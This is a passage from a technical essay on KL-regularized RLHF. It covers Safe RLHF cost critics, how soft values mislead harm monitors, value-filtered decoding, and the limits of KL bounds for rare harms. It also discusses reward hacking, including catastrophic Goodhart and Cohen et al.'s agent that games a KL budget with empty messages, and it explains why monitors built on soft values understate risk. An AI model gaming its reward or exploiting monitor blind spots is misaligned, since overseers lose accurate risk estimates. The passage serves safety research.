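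The critic's prediction can also stay at +1 during a training run while the average cost score falls from +1 to −1, if the KL divergence rises from 0 to 40 nats over the same period. Predictions from different rounds aren't comparable either, because each round uses the previous round's model as its new reference, which resets the KL divergence to zero.

The cost advantages, which measure whether a token made the predicted cost better or worse than expected, also contain KL. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.01, choosing that token adds an immediate cost of about 0.20, even if the token is harmless. But the actor always combines the cost advantages with the reward advantages, and their KL parts then add up to the intended penalty of $\beta/2$, apart from errors in the two critics. The split therefore mainly misleads people who read the cost critic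 by itself.

Adding the two critics' values would cancel the KL term, but the sum estimates $R+C$, which doesn't separate harm from helpfulness. To estimate expected harm, an auditor could instead sample complete answers and score them with the cost model, or train another critic on $C$ alone.

### Why the multiplier stays clean

Dai and colleagues update the multiplier with

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\eta\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

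where $\eta$ is a learning rate and $J_C$ is the average cost score minus the limit. They estimate $J_C$ from a moving average of the cost model's outputs on finished answers, which contain no KL. Suppose the limit is −3, the average score is −3.5 and answers carry 20 nats of KL. The moving average correctly shows that the policy is within the limit, and $\lambda$ falls. A rule that used the critic's prediction of −2.5 would raise it, and would push the model towards refusing more than the limit requires.

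The actor's loss therefore corresponds to a limit on harm plus $\beta/2$ times KL, while the multiplier enforces a limit on harm alone. If training settles at some positive $\lambda$, the average cost score equals the limit, and the policy is optimal for the problem Chittepu and colleagues state, except that the KL coefficient is $\beta(1+\lambda)/2$ instead of $\beta$. At $\lambda=9$, the coefficient is five times the one the designer chose, which keeps the model closer to its reference and makes it somewhat less helpful.

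### Later versions with and without the split

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to models that take images as well as text. Ji, Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty in both signals, divide by $1+\lambda$ and estimate $J_C$ from a moving average of cost-model outputs, so the same analysis applies to their critic. They also cap $\lambda$ because they found that ordinary multiplier updates could make training collapse.

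Ji and colleagues report improvements of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness, based on how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. Averaged over the three models and five benchmarks in their results, the trained models won about 68% of the safety comparisons and 72% of the helpfulness comparisons. Their ablations vary the amount of preference data and compare a fixed multiplier with an adaptive one, but none varies the KL penalty. With a fixed multiplier, results depended heavily on its value, and extreme values produced gibberish.

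*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) puts the whole KL penalty in the reward and states that it adds no per-token KL to the cost. Its cost model is a classifier that outputs a probability of harm. A cost critic that learned this signal exactly would predict the probability of harm that the classifier will assign, on average, to the finished answer, which is much easier to read as a risk estimate. The method also replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty weight of 20, which applies only when a batch's average cost is above the limit, and doesn't divide by $1+\lambda$.

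Human evaluators counted 17 unsafe answers from the new model and 86 from Safe RLHF on JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. On 1,172 other prompts, the new model's win rate against Safe RLHF was 59% for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, with ties counted as half. In five conversations that led up to a harmful request over several turns, the new model failed in two and Safe RLHF in three, but five conversations are too few to tell which is safer in this setting.

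Pandit and colleagues also trained models with every combination of the two cost models and the two training objectives. The table gives the share of answers that human evaluators judged safe.

| Cost model | Training objective | Their own test prompts | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Certifiable Safe RLHF | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 75.3% | 71.0% |
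| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Certifiable Safe RLHF | 93.6% | 91.5% |

The gain between the first two rows may not come only from removing KL from the cost, because the objectives also differ in the fixed penalty, the cutoff at the limit and the missing division. Moving the KL term without the division also changes how strongly it holds the policy to the reference. At a multiplier of 20, the split would weight KL at $10.5\beta$ relative to the scores, while Certifiable Safe RLHF weights it at $\beta$. The published training settings don't give a value for $\beta$, so we can't tell how much more loosely Certifiable Safe RLHF held the policy in practice.

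The cost model may be a bigger source of error than the KL term. On 1,000 labeled answers from the Safe RLHF test data, Pandit and colleagues found that the original cost model flagged all 534 unsafe answers but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Their classifier, trained on the same data, flagged 526 of the unsafe answers and 22 of the safe ones. They blame the rankings, which raise a safe answer's score whenever annotators rank it as slightly more harmful than another safe answer. This error is also pessimistic, and it does reach the multiplier, because the moving average uses the cost model's scores.

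No experiment in these three papers isolates the effect of the KL penalty's placement or compares the cost critic's predictions with the scores of finished answers.

### KL in the reward or in the loss

Designers can also keep the KL penalty out of every critic by adding it directly to the actor's loss. Each critic's target then contains only the task's reward or cost. If the penalty is instead part of the reward, or of the cost as in Safe RLHF, the critic learns to predict it too. GRPO, which has no critic, made it popular to put the penalty in the actor's loss.

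The two placements don't train the policy in the same way, even with the same estimate of KL. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare them for two common estimates. With $\rho_t=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$, these are

$$K_1=-\log\rho_t,\qquad K_3=\rho_t-1-\log\rho_t$$

Both equal the KL divergence on average when the tokens come from the current policy. $K_3$ is never negative and usually varies less. But an unbiased estimate of a quantity need not give an unbiased gradient. Changing the policy changes the average of an estimate $K$ in two ways, through the formula and through which answers the policy samples:

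$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[K]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla K]+\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[K\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Putting $K$ in the loss gives only the first term of the gradient, because automatic differentiation can't pass through the sampling, while putting it in the reward gives only the second. For $K_1$, the first term averages to zero, so putting it in the reward gives the whole gradient, and putting it in the loss adds noise without regularizing.

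$K_3$ is biased in either position. In the reward, it can push the policy away from the reference. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the reference gives it 0.5. When the policy chooses that token, $K_1$ is −6.2, so the penalty becomes a bonus that makes the token more likely. $K_3$ is about 493, which heavily penalizes a token that the policy should use more. In the loss, $K_3$ gives the gradient of the forward KL divergence, $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, at each token. This still pulls the policy towards the reference, but the stated objective penalizes the reverse KL divergence, $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

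Shah and colleagues trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on math problems, with four KL coefficients from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimate and placement | Would a critic learn the KL? | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K₁ in the reward | Yes | Unbiased | Stable |
| K₁ in the loss | No | Biased (zero on average) | Unstable at several coefficients |
| K₃ in the reward | Yes | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every coefficient |
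| K₃ in the loss | No | Biased | Stable |

Of the two stable settings, $K_1$ in the reward gave better models. At a coefficient of 0.05, one model scored on average 6% higher on math and 19% higher on science questions outside the training domain, and the other scored 16% and 4% higher. Placing either estimate in both the reward and the loss also gives an unbiased gradient, and in a smaller test both versions beat $K_3$ in the loss.

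These gradient results hold when the current policy writes the answers. In asynchronous training, a slightly outdated copy of the model writes them, and all four settings are biased. The same two settings stayed stable, including in cases where training without a KL penalty did not. The main experiments used no critic and no cost model, so they measure how well a policy trains under each setting, not how well a cost critic would predict harm.

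Safe RLHF puts $K_1$ in its reward and cost, which gives an unbiased gradient. Moving $K_1$ to the loss would keep the KL penalty out of the cost critic's estimates but remove the regularization. Using $K_3$ in the loss instead would keep the KL penalty out of both critics' estimates, but it would change the penalty and might reduce performance somewhat.

Designers could also remove the KL penalty from the cost critic's target without changing the policy's objective. If they put a penalty of $\beta(1+\lambda)/2$ times KL in the reward and none in the cost, the combined signal after division by $1+\lambda$ is the same as when the penalty is split between reward and cost. But the reward critic's target then shifts whenever $\lambda$ changes. A third critic for KL alone would avoid this, much as Zhan and colleagues use a separate critic for entropy in robot control. Comparing Safe RLHF trained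 with the split against either alternative, using the same reward model, cost model and multiplier rule, would isolate the effect of KL in the cost signal.

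## Estimating harm from the soft value of an unfinished response

A developer may want to know how likely a language model's unfinished response is to turn out harmful, so that a monitor can stop it in time. Safe RLHF's cost critic gives one such estimate, but it includes part of the KL penalty. Ordinary training with a KL penalty also assigns a soft value to every unfinished response, which several methods learn or imply. Because this value gives extra weight to the best possible continuations, it is not a risk estimate, though it is easily mistaken for one.

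### An average that favors good continuations

Suppose a model has written a partial response $s$ and receives a reward $R$ only for the complete response. If the model's own tokens are all that can be added to the text, we can treat the rest of the response as a single action and apply the identity that Schulman and colleagues derived for one decision. The highest achievable value of expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model is then

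$$F(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\exp(R/\beta)\;\big|\;s\big]$$

where the average covers all the ways in which the reference model might finish the response.

Working backwards one token at a time gives the same result. The soft value of $s$ is $\beta$ times the log of the average of $\exp(F(sa)/\beta)$ over the reference model's next tokens $a$. Each $\exp(F(sa)/\beta)$ is an average of $\exp(R/\beta)$ over the continuations of $sa$, so the logarithms and exponentials cancel between steps. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proves that this formula gives the optimal soft value at every point in a response. The formula fails when a tool returns random results, for the same reason that the optimistic backups described earlier do.

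Like the values from those backups, $F(s)$ lies between a mean and a maximum, in this case the mean and maximum reward over the reference model's continuations. It is close to the mean when $\beta$ is large. As $\beta$ approaches zero, it approaches the maximum, so one good continuation is enough to give a high value, however unlikely it is.

### When the reference model would cause harm 90% of the time

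Suppose a harmful response has a reward of −1, a safe one has a reward of 0, and the reference model would finish a given partial response harmfully 90% of the time. The soft value of that partial response is $\beta\log(0.1+0.9e^{-1/\beta})$. The ideal tuned model, which maximizes the regularized objective exactly, multiplies the reference model's probability of each harmful continuation by $e^{-1/\beta}$ and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1.

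| β | Mean reward, reference model | Soft value | Harm probability, ideal tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.9 | −0.02 | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.23 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.75 | 0.55 |
| 1 | −0.9 | −0.84 | 0.77 |
| 10 | −0.9 | −0.90 | 0.89 |

At $\beta=0.1$, someone who reads the soft value as an expected reward would infer a 23% chance of harm. This greatly understates the risk for the reference model, whose true chance of harm is 90%, and overstates it for the ideal tuned model, whose true chance is 0.04%. Nearly all of the 23% is the KL penalty for steering away from harm. A monitor that stops any response with more than a 50% chance of harm would stop the reference model's response if it used the mean reward, but not if it used the soft value.

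Most real models are somewhere between these two. For any policy $\pi$, the same identity gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]=F(s)-\beta\big(\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the ideal tuned model. The soft value is thus optimistic for every model that diverges more from the ideal than from the reference. If training has reduced harm only from 90% to 50%, the model's plain value is −0.5, while the soft value is still −0.23.

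As with the fall on the wet floor, making the harm more severe hardly changes the soft value at a low $\beta$. If harmful responses scored −100, the mean reward would be −90, but the soft value at $\beta=0.1$ would still be −0.23. That estimate is reasonable only if the model will avoid the harmful continuations.

If the reward has only two possible values and the soft value is exact, an auditor can work out the reference model's harm probability:

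$$p=\frac{1-e^{F(s)/\beta}}{1-e^{-1/\beta}}$$

But when harm is rare, small errors in the soft value cause large errors in the inferred probability. At $\beta=0.1$, a harm probability of 1% corresponds to a soft value of −0.001. If a critic underestimates this value by 0.01, the auditor will infer a probability of about 10%. The same error in a critic that predicts plain value would raise the inferred probability from 1% to only 2%.

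### What a log-ratio leaves out

Comparing the tuned model's token probabilities with the reference model's gives information about soft values without a critic. For the ideal tuned model,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=F(sa)-F(s)$$

Adding these terms over the tokens written so far gives $F(s)-F(x)$, where $x$ is the prompt.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, score the individual steps of a solution with log-ratios, although they train only on whether the final answer is right. They define the reward of a complete response as $\beta$ times its log-ratio and prove that the sum over an unfinished response is the exponential average described above. They call this an exact expectation of the final reward, but it equals the mean only if every continuation has the same reward.

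They also prove that the score lies between the mean and the maximum, and they consider this an advantage. When a weak model rarely finds the correct solution to a hard problem, a mean over its sampled continuations can make a good step look bad. A score closer to the maximum may therefore help in mathematics, but when used to estimate harm, it makes a dangerous partial response look safer than it is.

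With $\beta=0.05$, their models were better at picking the best of several solutions to problems from MATH, a standard benchmark, than a method that labels each step by sampling continuations. That method also took about 39 times as much computation to prepare. Ranking answers to the same prompt doesn't require $F(x)$, because $F(x)$ is the same for all of them, but estimating risk does.

For example, at $\beta=0.1$, $F(x)$ is −0.23 if the reference model causes harm on the prompt 90% of the time and −0.01 if it does so 10% of the time. A complete harmful response then has a log-ratio score of −0.77 on the first prompt and −0.99 on the second, so the same harm looks less serious on the prompt where it is more likely. Before the first token, the score is 0 for both prompts.

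Even differences between soft values are reliable only if the tuned model fits the optimum exactly. Zhang points out that partway through training, a model's log-ratios need not correspond to any consistent set of values. Some training methods also have a different optimum. The token-level version of Zhang's method updates each token's probability using ordinary advantages, so its log-ratios reflect the mean reward of the model that generated the training data. To interpret a log-ratio, an auditor therefore has to know how developers trained the model.

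Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, supply the missing term with an extra output $V_\theta(s)$ on the policy network:

$$Q_\theta(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+V_\theta(s)$$

Training fits this sum to the reward the current model receives, minus its later KL penalties. $V_\theta$ therefore estimates a soft value on an absolute scale and should approach $F$ as training converges. In summarization and dialogue tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, the method optimized the regularized reward about as well as PPO, and a language-model judge preferred its responses. A monitor could use $V_\theta$ to compare prompts, but it would still have to separate expected harm from the KL penalty.

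### Estimating the value from sampled continuations

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo samples responses with a chosen property by extending several partial responses in parallel, copying the promising ones and dropping others. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) trains a "twist function" to decide which partial responses are promising. For each partial response, the best twist function averages the scores of the complete responses that the base model would generate from it. If a complete response's score is $\exp(R/\beta)$, the result is $\exp(F(s)/\beta)$, up to a constant.

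The same method can estimate the probability that the base model responds harmfully to a prompt. If harmful responses score 1 and safe ones score 0, this probability is the average score of the base model's responses. A poor twist function makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. Zhao and colleagues found the method effective for sampling undesirable outputs from a pretrained model, which helps developers search for failures.

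A soft value estimated from sampled continuations is too low on average, because the estimate takes the logarithm of a sample average. In the 90% example, four sampled continuations are all harmful 66% of the time, and the estimate is then −1. At $\beta=0.1$, the average estimate from four continuations is −0.70, while the true soft value is −0.23. With one continuation, the estimate is that continuation's reward.

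A critic trained with squared error to predict the reward of the reference model's responses learns their mean reward, −0.9. This is the right quantity for monitoring that model.

Many decoding methods train a critic of this kind on the base model's responses, then steer generation by multiplying each token's probability by $\exp(V/\beta)$, where $V$ is the critic's estimate. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, object that such a critic learns only from what the base model would write, while the aim is to produce better responses. They repeatedly generate new responses with steering on and retrain the critic on them. On a dialogue task judged by GPT-4, the steered model had a 77.5% win rate against the base model. However, the retrained critic predicts the steered model's reward, so it is likely to be too optimistic about the base model without steering.

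### Filtering tokens by the plain probability of harm

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) estimates the plain probability $V$ that a response will be safe if the base model finishes it. A small classifier predicts $V$ from the model's internal activations. The method discards any candidate token for which $V$ is below a threshold $c$ and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

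If $V$ is exact and at least one token passes the filter at every step, the method never makes a safe response less likely, and every partial response it generates has at least probability $c$ of ending safely. $V$ is calculated for the base model continuing without a filter, so it underestimates the filtered model's probability of ending safely.

Einbinder and colleagues also limit how often the filter changes responses that would have been safe anyway. Under the base model, the average of $V$ over the next token equals its current value, so $V$ seldom falls very low in a response that ends safely. If the base model is safe with probability $p$ on every prompt, the share of safe responses that trigger the filter is at most

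$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

With $p=0.9$ and $c=0.5$, the limit is 11%. With $p=0.1$, as in the example above, the formula gives 900%, which sets no limit. The guarantee also requires exact values, so in practice the threshold is calibrated on a separate set of safe responses.

They compared the filter with controlled decoding, which uses exponential weights like those in Liu and colleagues' method. An error in $V$ can change every token's weight in controlled decoding, but it affects the filter only if it moves a token across the threshold. The table shows the share of responses judged harmless, with and without heavy random noise added to the value estimates.

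| Dataset | Base model | Filter | Controlled decoding | Filter, heavy noise | Controlled decoding, heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 79.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 88.5% | 89.5% | 87.0% |

The filter did better than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons across three datasets and five noise levels. But controlled decoding was run at a setting equivalent to $\beta=5$, where a token certain to lead to a safe response gains at most 22% in weight relative to one certain to lead to a harmful response. This setting was chosen to match the two methods' constraints, and it is the weakest of the five tried elsewhere. Across the full range of settings, the filter stayed closer to the base model's responses than controlled decoding did, and its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was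 comparable or sometimes better. The same Llama model labeled the classifier's training data and judged the results, so the classifier may have learned some of the judge's mistakes.

### Why some harm always remains

A filter can remove a token completely, but a KL penalty never reduces a response's probability to zero in the ideal tuned model. With rewards of −1 for harm and 0 for safety, Zhang's formula for two reward levels becomes

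$$\frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(\text{harm})}{P_{\text{tuned}}(\text{safe})}=e^{-1/\beta}\,\frac{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{harm})}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{safe})}$$

The factor $e^{-1/\beta}$ is positive for every $\beta > 0$, so any harmful response the reference model might give keeps some probability. At $\beta=0.1$, a type of harm that the reference model causes once in 1,000 responses would still occur about 45 times in a billion responses.

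Training may also stop well short of this minimum. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a harmful response only when the model samples it. At a harm probability of 0.0004, this happens only about once in 2,400 samples.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, found such a plateau in a small test. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to complete the words "This man is a" with at most two tokens, which let them calculate the total probability of outputs containing words from a list of mostly swear words. PPO and a similar method reduced this probability quickly at first, then made little progress. Their own method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find low-reward responses and then directly lowers the main model's probability of giving them. It reached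 a much lower probability of bad outputs with nearly the same average reward.

They also trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters and counted responses whose reward fell below a strict threshold. RePULSe improved the trade-off between average return and the frequency of these bad responses, but for the smaller model it did so only where bad responses were already rare. The average return includes the KL penalty, so it is the trained model's own soft value. Models with similar soft values can therefore differ in how often they fail badly.

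In these tests, Zhao and colleagues used fairly high KL coefficients, 0.2 for the smaller model and 2 for the larger one, so that training could come close to convergence with limited computation. At a coefficient of 2, a reward 10 points lower makes a response only about 150 times less likely relative to the reference, so the penalty itself preserves some bad responses.

Lower coefficients allow the ideal tuned model to be less harmful, but training took longer to converge. RePULSe uses twice as many samples per update, so for a fair comparison it gets half as many passes through the prompts. After two passes at lower coefficients, it could beat standard methods given two passes, but it was far behind those given four. Zhao and colleagues expect it to do better with enough computation, as it did in the small test without a KL penalty.

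Developers may not observe harm this rare before deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a failure triggered by one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably miss it, but ten billion prompts in deployment would include about 100 that trigger it.

One forecasting method scores how close a model comes to failing on each test prompt, fits a line to the highest scores and extends it to rarer prompts. In a test on real user prompts marked as toxic, the measure of risk was the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. The scores contained no KL penalty, so regularized values can't explain the low forecasts. One possible cause is that deployment includes rare kinds of prompts that the test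 set lacks.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model to make the forecast more accurate. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that directly minimizes risk. Both approaches lowered the worst-case risk by about the same amount. On ordinary prompts, the new method changed the model's first-token probabilities over 100 times less than direct risk minimization did, as measured by KL divergence. In a gridworld with rare traps, it reduced the error by a factor of 14, but training the agent simply to maximize reward worked about as well.

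## Small KL divergence as evidence of low risk

Developers also use a small KL divergence by itself as evidence of safety. If the reference model rarely causes harm and the trained model has stayed close to it, the trained model should rarely cause harm either. This argument doesn't need a critic, so it avoids the errors in soft values. But it works badly for rare harms, and it depends on the reference model being as safe as developers think.

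### What a small divergence guarantees

Let $p$ be the probability that the reference model responds harmfully and $q$ the same probability for the trained model. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the difference:

$$|q-p|\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

This divergence is measured over whole responses and averaged over prompts. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses a looser bound of this kind to limit how much harm a model can learn from fine-tuning data. The square-root term in that bound is twice as large, and the bound also adds the rate at which a guardrail model misses harmful text.

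At a divergence of 0.02 nats, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.1. At 2 nats, the bound reaches 1 and rules nothing out. Even below that it gives little comfort about rare harms, because it limits the difference between $p$ and $q$ but not their ratio. The smallest divergence that can turn $p$ into $q$ is

$$q\log\frac qp+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

Suppose the reference model does something harmful once in a million responses.

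| New probability of harm | Smallest KL (nats) | Increase the square-root bound allows at that KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.006 | 5 percentage points |
| 1% | 0.08 | 20 percentage points |
| 10% | 1.06 | 73 percentage points |
| 100% | 13.8 | No limit |

A KL divergence of only 1.06 nats is enough to raise the probability of a harmful response from one in a million to 10%. At $\beta=0.1$, the ideal tuned model would make this change if a flawed reward scored the harmful response just 1.16 higher than the others. Averaging makes the change even harder to notice. Over a response of 500 tokens, 1.06 nats is about 0.002 per token. If the model always misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000 and is unchanged on the rest, the divergence is 13.8 nats on that prompt but only 0.014 on average.

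A larger divergence doesn't necessarily mean more risk, either. Suppose a developer samples ten responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The resulting policy can be 1.40 nats from the reference. But it can return a harmful response only if at least one of the ten samples is harmful, so a one-in-a-million risk rises to at most one in 100,000. For the same reason, no response becomes more than ten times as likely. A limit on KL restricts only the average logarithm of these probability ratios, so it can allow a few of them to be very large.

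### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

Developers also use the KL penalty to limit the damage from errors in a learned reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the learned reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true utility of a response and $X$ is the error. Whether a small divergence limits the damage depends on how often the reference model's responses have extremely high errors. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that $X$ exceeds $t$ falls more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every $a>0$.

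If the learned reward is heavy-tailed, it can grow without limit while the divergence goes to zero. The proof takes a high threshold $t$ and raises the probability of a reward above $t$ to $c/t$, leaving the relative probabilities on each side unchanged. These responses each have a reward of more than $t$, so together they add at least about $c$ to the average. For large $t$, the divergence is roughly

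$$\frac ct\,\log\frac{c/t}{P_{\text{ref}}(U>t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the expression shrinks to zero. Suppose $P_{\text{ref}}(U>t)=t^{-3}$ and $c=10$. At $t=1{,}000$, the policy gives an extreme response 1% of the time, at a divergence of 0.15 nats. At $t=1{,}000{,}000$, it does so once in 100,000 responses, at a divergence of 0.0003 nats. The average reward rises by more than 10 in both cases. With the exponential tail $e^{-t}$, the divergence would approach 10 nats as $t$ grows.

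The result applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and a policy can reweight complete texts in any way. If the true utility is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference model's average as the divergence shrinks. The model then gets an enormous learned reward but is no more useful than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The worst-case interpretation of soft values doesn't help, because a heavy-tailed error lies outside the reward changes it covers.

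A small KL divergence limits changes in failure probability more than changes in reward, because the square-root bound still applies to failure probability. It does not limit the change in expected cost if the severity of harm is heavy-tailed. With the same tail as in the example, a policy 0.0003 nats from its reference could cause a harm with a cost above one million once in 100,000 responses, which adds more than 10 to the expected cost.

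A KL penalty does suffice if the error $X$ is light-tailed and, under the reference model, independent of the true utility $V$. The optimal policy weights each response by $\exp(U/\beta)=\exp(V/\beta)\exp(X/\beta)$. Because $V$ and $X$ are independent, the factor $\exp(X/\beta)$ doesn't affect the distribution of $V$, and the policy favors useful responses as if the reward had no error. Kwa and colleagues prove that under these conditions, if utility has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero.

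Independence between error and utility is a strong assumption, and it is not enough to assume instead that the error averages zero at every level of utility. In one counterexample, the error can be large for responses of ordinary utility but is zero for very good and very bad ones. Selecting for an extremely high learned reward then picks ordinary responses with large positive errors, and the average utility returns to its level before selection.

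Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which kind of tail real reward models have. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with the larger one. The rewards mostly looked normally distributed, which means light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that output the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

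This is good evidence that these two models don't permit the extreme failure, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. The search doesn't show that the models' errors are independent of utility, and Kwa and colleagues think they probably aren't. Dependence would explain why earlier experiments found that true performance eventually falls as training pushes a learned reward higher. A bounded reward also prevents the extreme failure, but if a designer clips the rewards of a stock-trading agent, the agent has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

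### A reference that only imitates people

So far, we have assumed that the reference is trustworthy. In practice, it is usually a model trained to imitate people, and *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to an imitator doesn't keep an agent close to the people it imitates. Suppose people never take some action, but the imitator takes it once in 1,000 times and the agent matches the imitator exactly. The agent's divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the people is infinite. Imitation training doesn't prevent this because it limits the divergence in the opposite direction, that of the people from the imitator.

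Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of every computable hypothesis about how people behave, giving simpler hypotheses more weight. Any hypothesis that fits past behavior has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts actions that pursue the agent's reward. Past data can't distinguish the two, so the variant's weight relative to the original depends only on how much longer its description is. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, that relative weight isn't very small.

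An agent can therefore wait for such an event and then follow the variant. The switch increases the KL divergence, but later steps add almost nothing, because the imitator now assigns high probability to the variant's behavior. If the variant's share is one in 1,000, the total KL divergence is at most $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats, whether the agent continues for 100 steps or a million. More training data helps very little, because it rules out events that have already happened, but the simplest event yet to happen becomes more complex extremely slowly.

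Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a chat, Mixtral played the student, and the agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Mixtral was also the reference policy. Cohen and colleagues gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode instead of a KL penalty.

The agents learned to send empty messages because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and reliably earned a reward of 0.5. The first few empty messages used much of the KL budget. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so each additional empty message used less. With a 20-nat budget, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's teaching to that of the 10-nat agents in 85% of comparisons and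 to that of the 20-nat agents in 89%.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Cohen and colleagues doubt that one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from human behavior than from Mixtral. Longer episodes with the same total budget didn't make silence less frequent, and with 20 nats they made it more frequent, even though the divergence per token fell. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can switch an imitator into a simple pattern with little KL divergence, but the theorem also requires dangerous strategies to be similarly simple, which the experiment doesn't show.

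The proposed alternative is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about human behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If people would never take an action under one of these hypotheses, the imitator gives that action zero probability. The resulting probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. With suitable settings, the set contains the true description of human behavior with high probability. When it does, no action is more likely under the imitator than under the people, so an agent with a KL divergence of at most 10 nats from the imitator is also within 10 nats of the people.

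Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator at scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step towards it, but they are reluctant to rely on an ensemble where failure would be catastrophic. Even an exact version would give a firm guarantee only for actions that people never take, and would still have the rare-event problem for harms that people occasionally cause.

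### References that are too confident

A reference can also make the opposite mistake and give too little probability to reasonable actions. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found this in robot control, where the reference is often a neural network trained on a few expert runs. The network predicts a bell curve over actions, with a mean $\mu_0$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_0$. Far from the demonstrations it should be uncertain, but $\sigma_0$ instead collapsed towards zero. For a policy with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence for a single action dimension is

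$$\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac12$$

If $\sigma=0.1$ and the means differ by 0.5, the divergence is 12.5 nats at $\sigma_0=0.1$ and about 1,300 nats at $\sigma_0=0.01$. With $\beta=0.1$, the second divergence subtracts about 130 from the robot's reward at each step, more than a penalty of 100 for a fall. A soft critic could then assign a safe detour a lower value than a fall, only because no expert had demonstrated it. The soft value of the detour is extremely pessimistic, and the large divergence is almost no evidence of danger.

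Rudner and colleagues fixed a reference policy's mean actions at 60% of the best performance and varied only its variance. Smaller variances made the KL term and the gradients explode, and the robots learned more slowly or not at all. Neither setting a minimum variance nor using ensembles of networks solved the problem. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data, worked much better. On a door-opening task with the same mean actions, robots trained with its variances succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while those trained with neural-network variances never exceeded 20%. These experiments show that the penalty misdirects training, but they measured task performance, not how often the robots failed dangerously.

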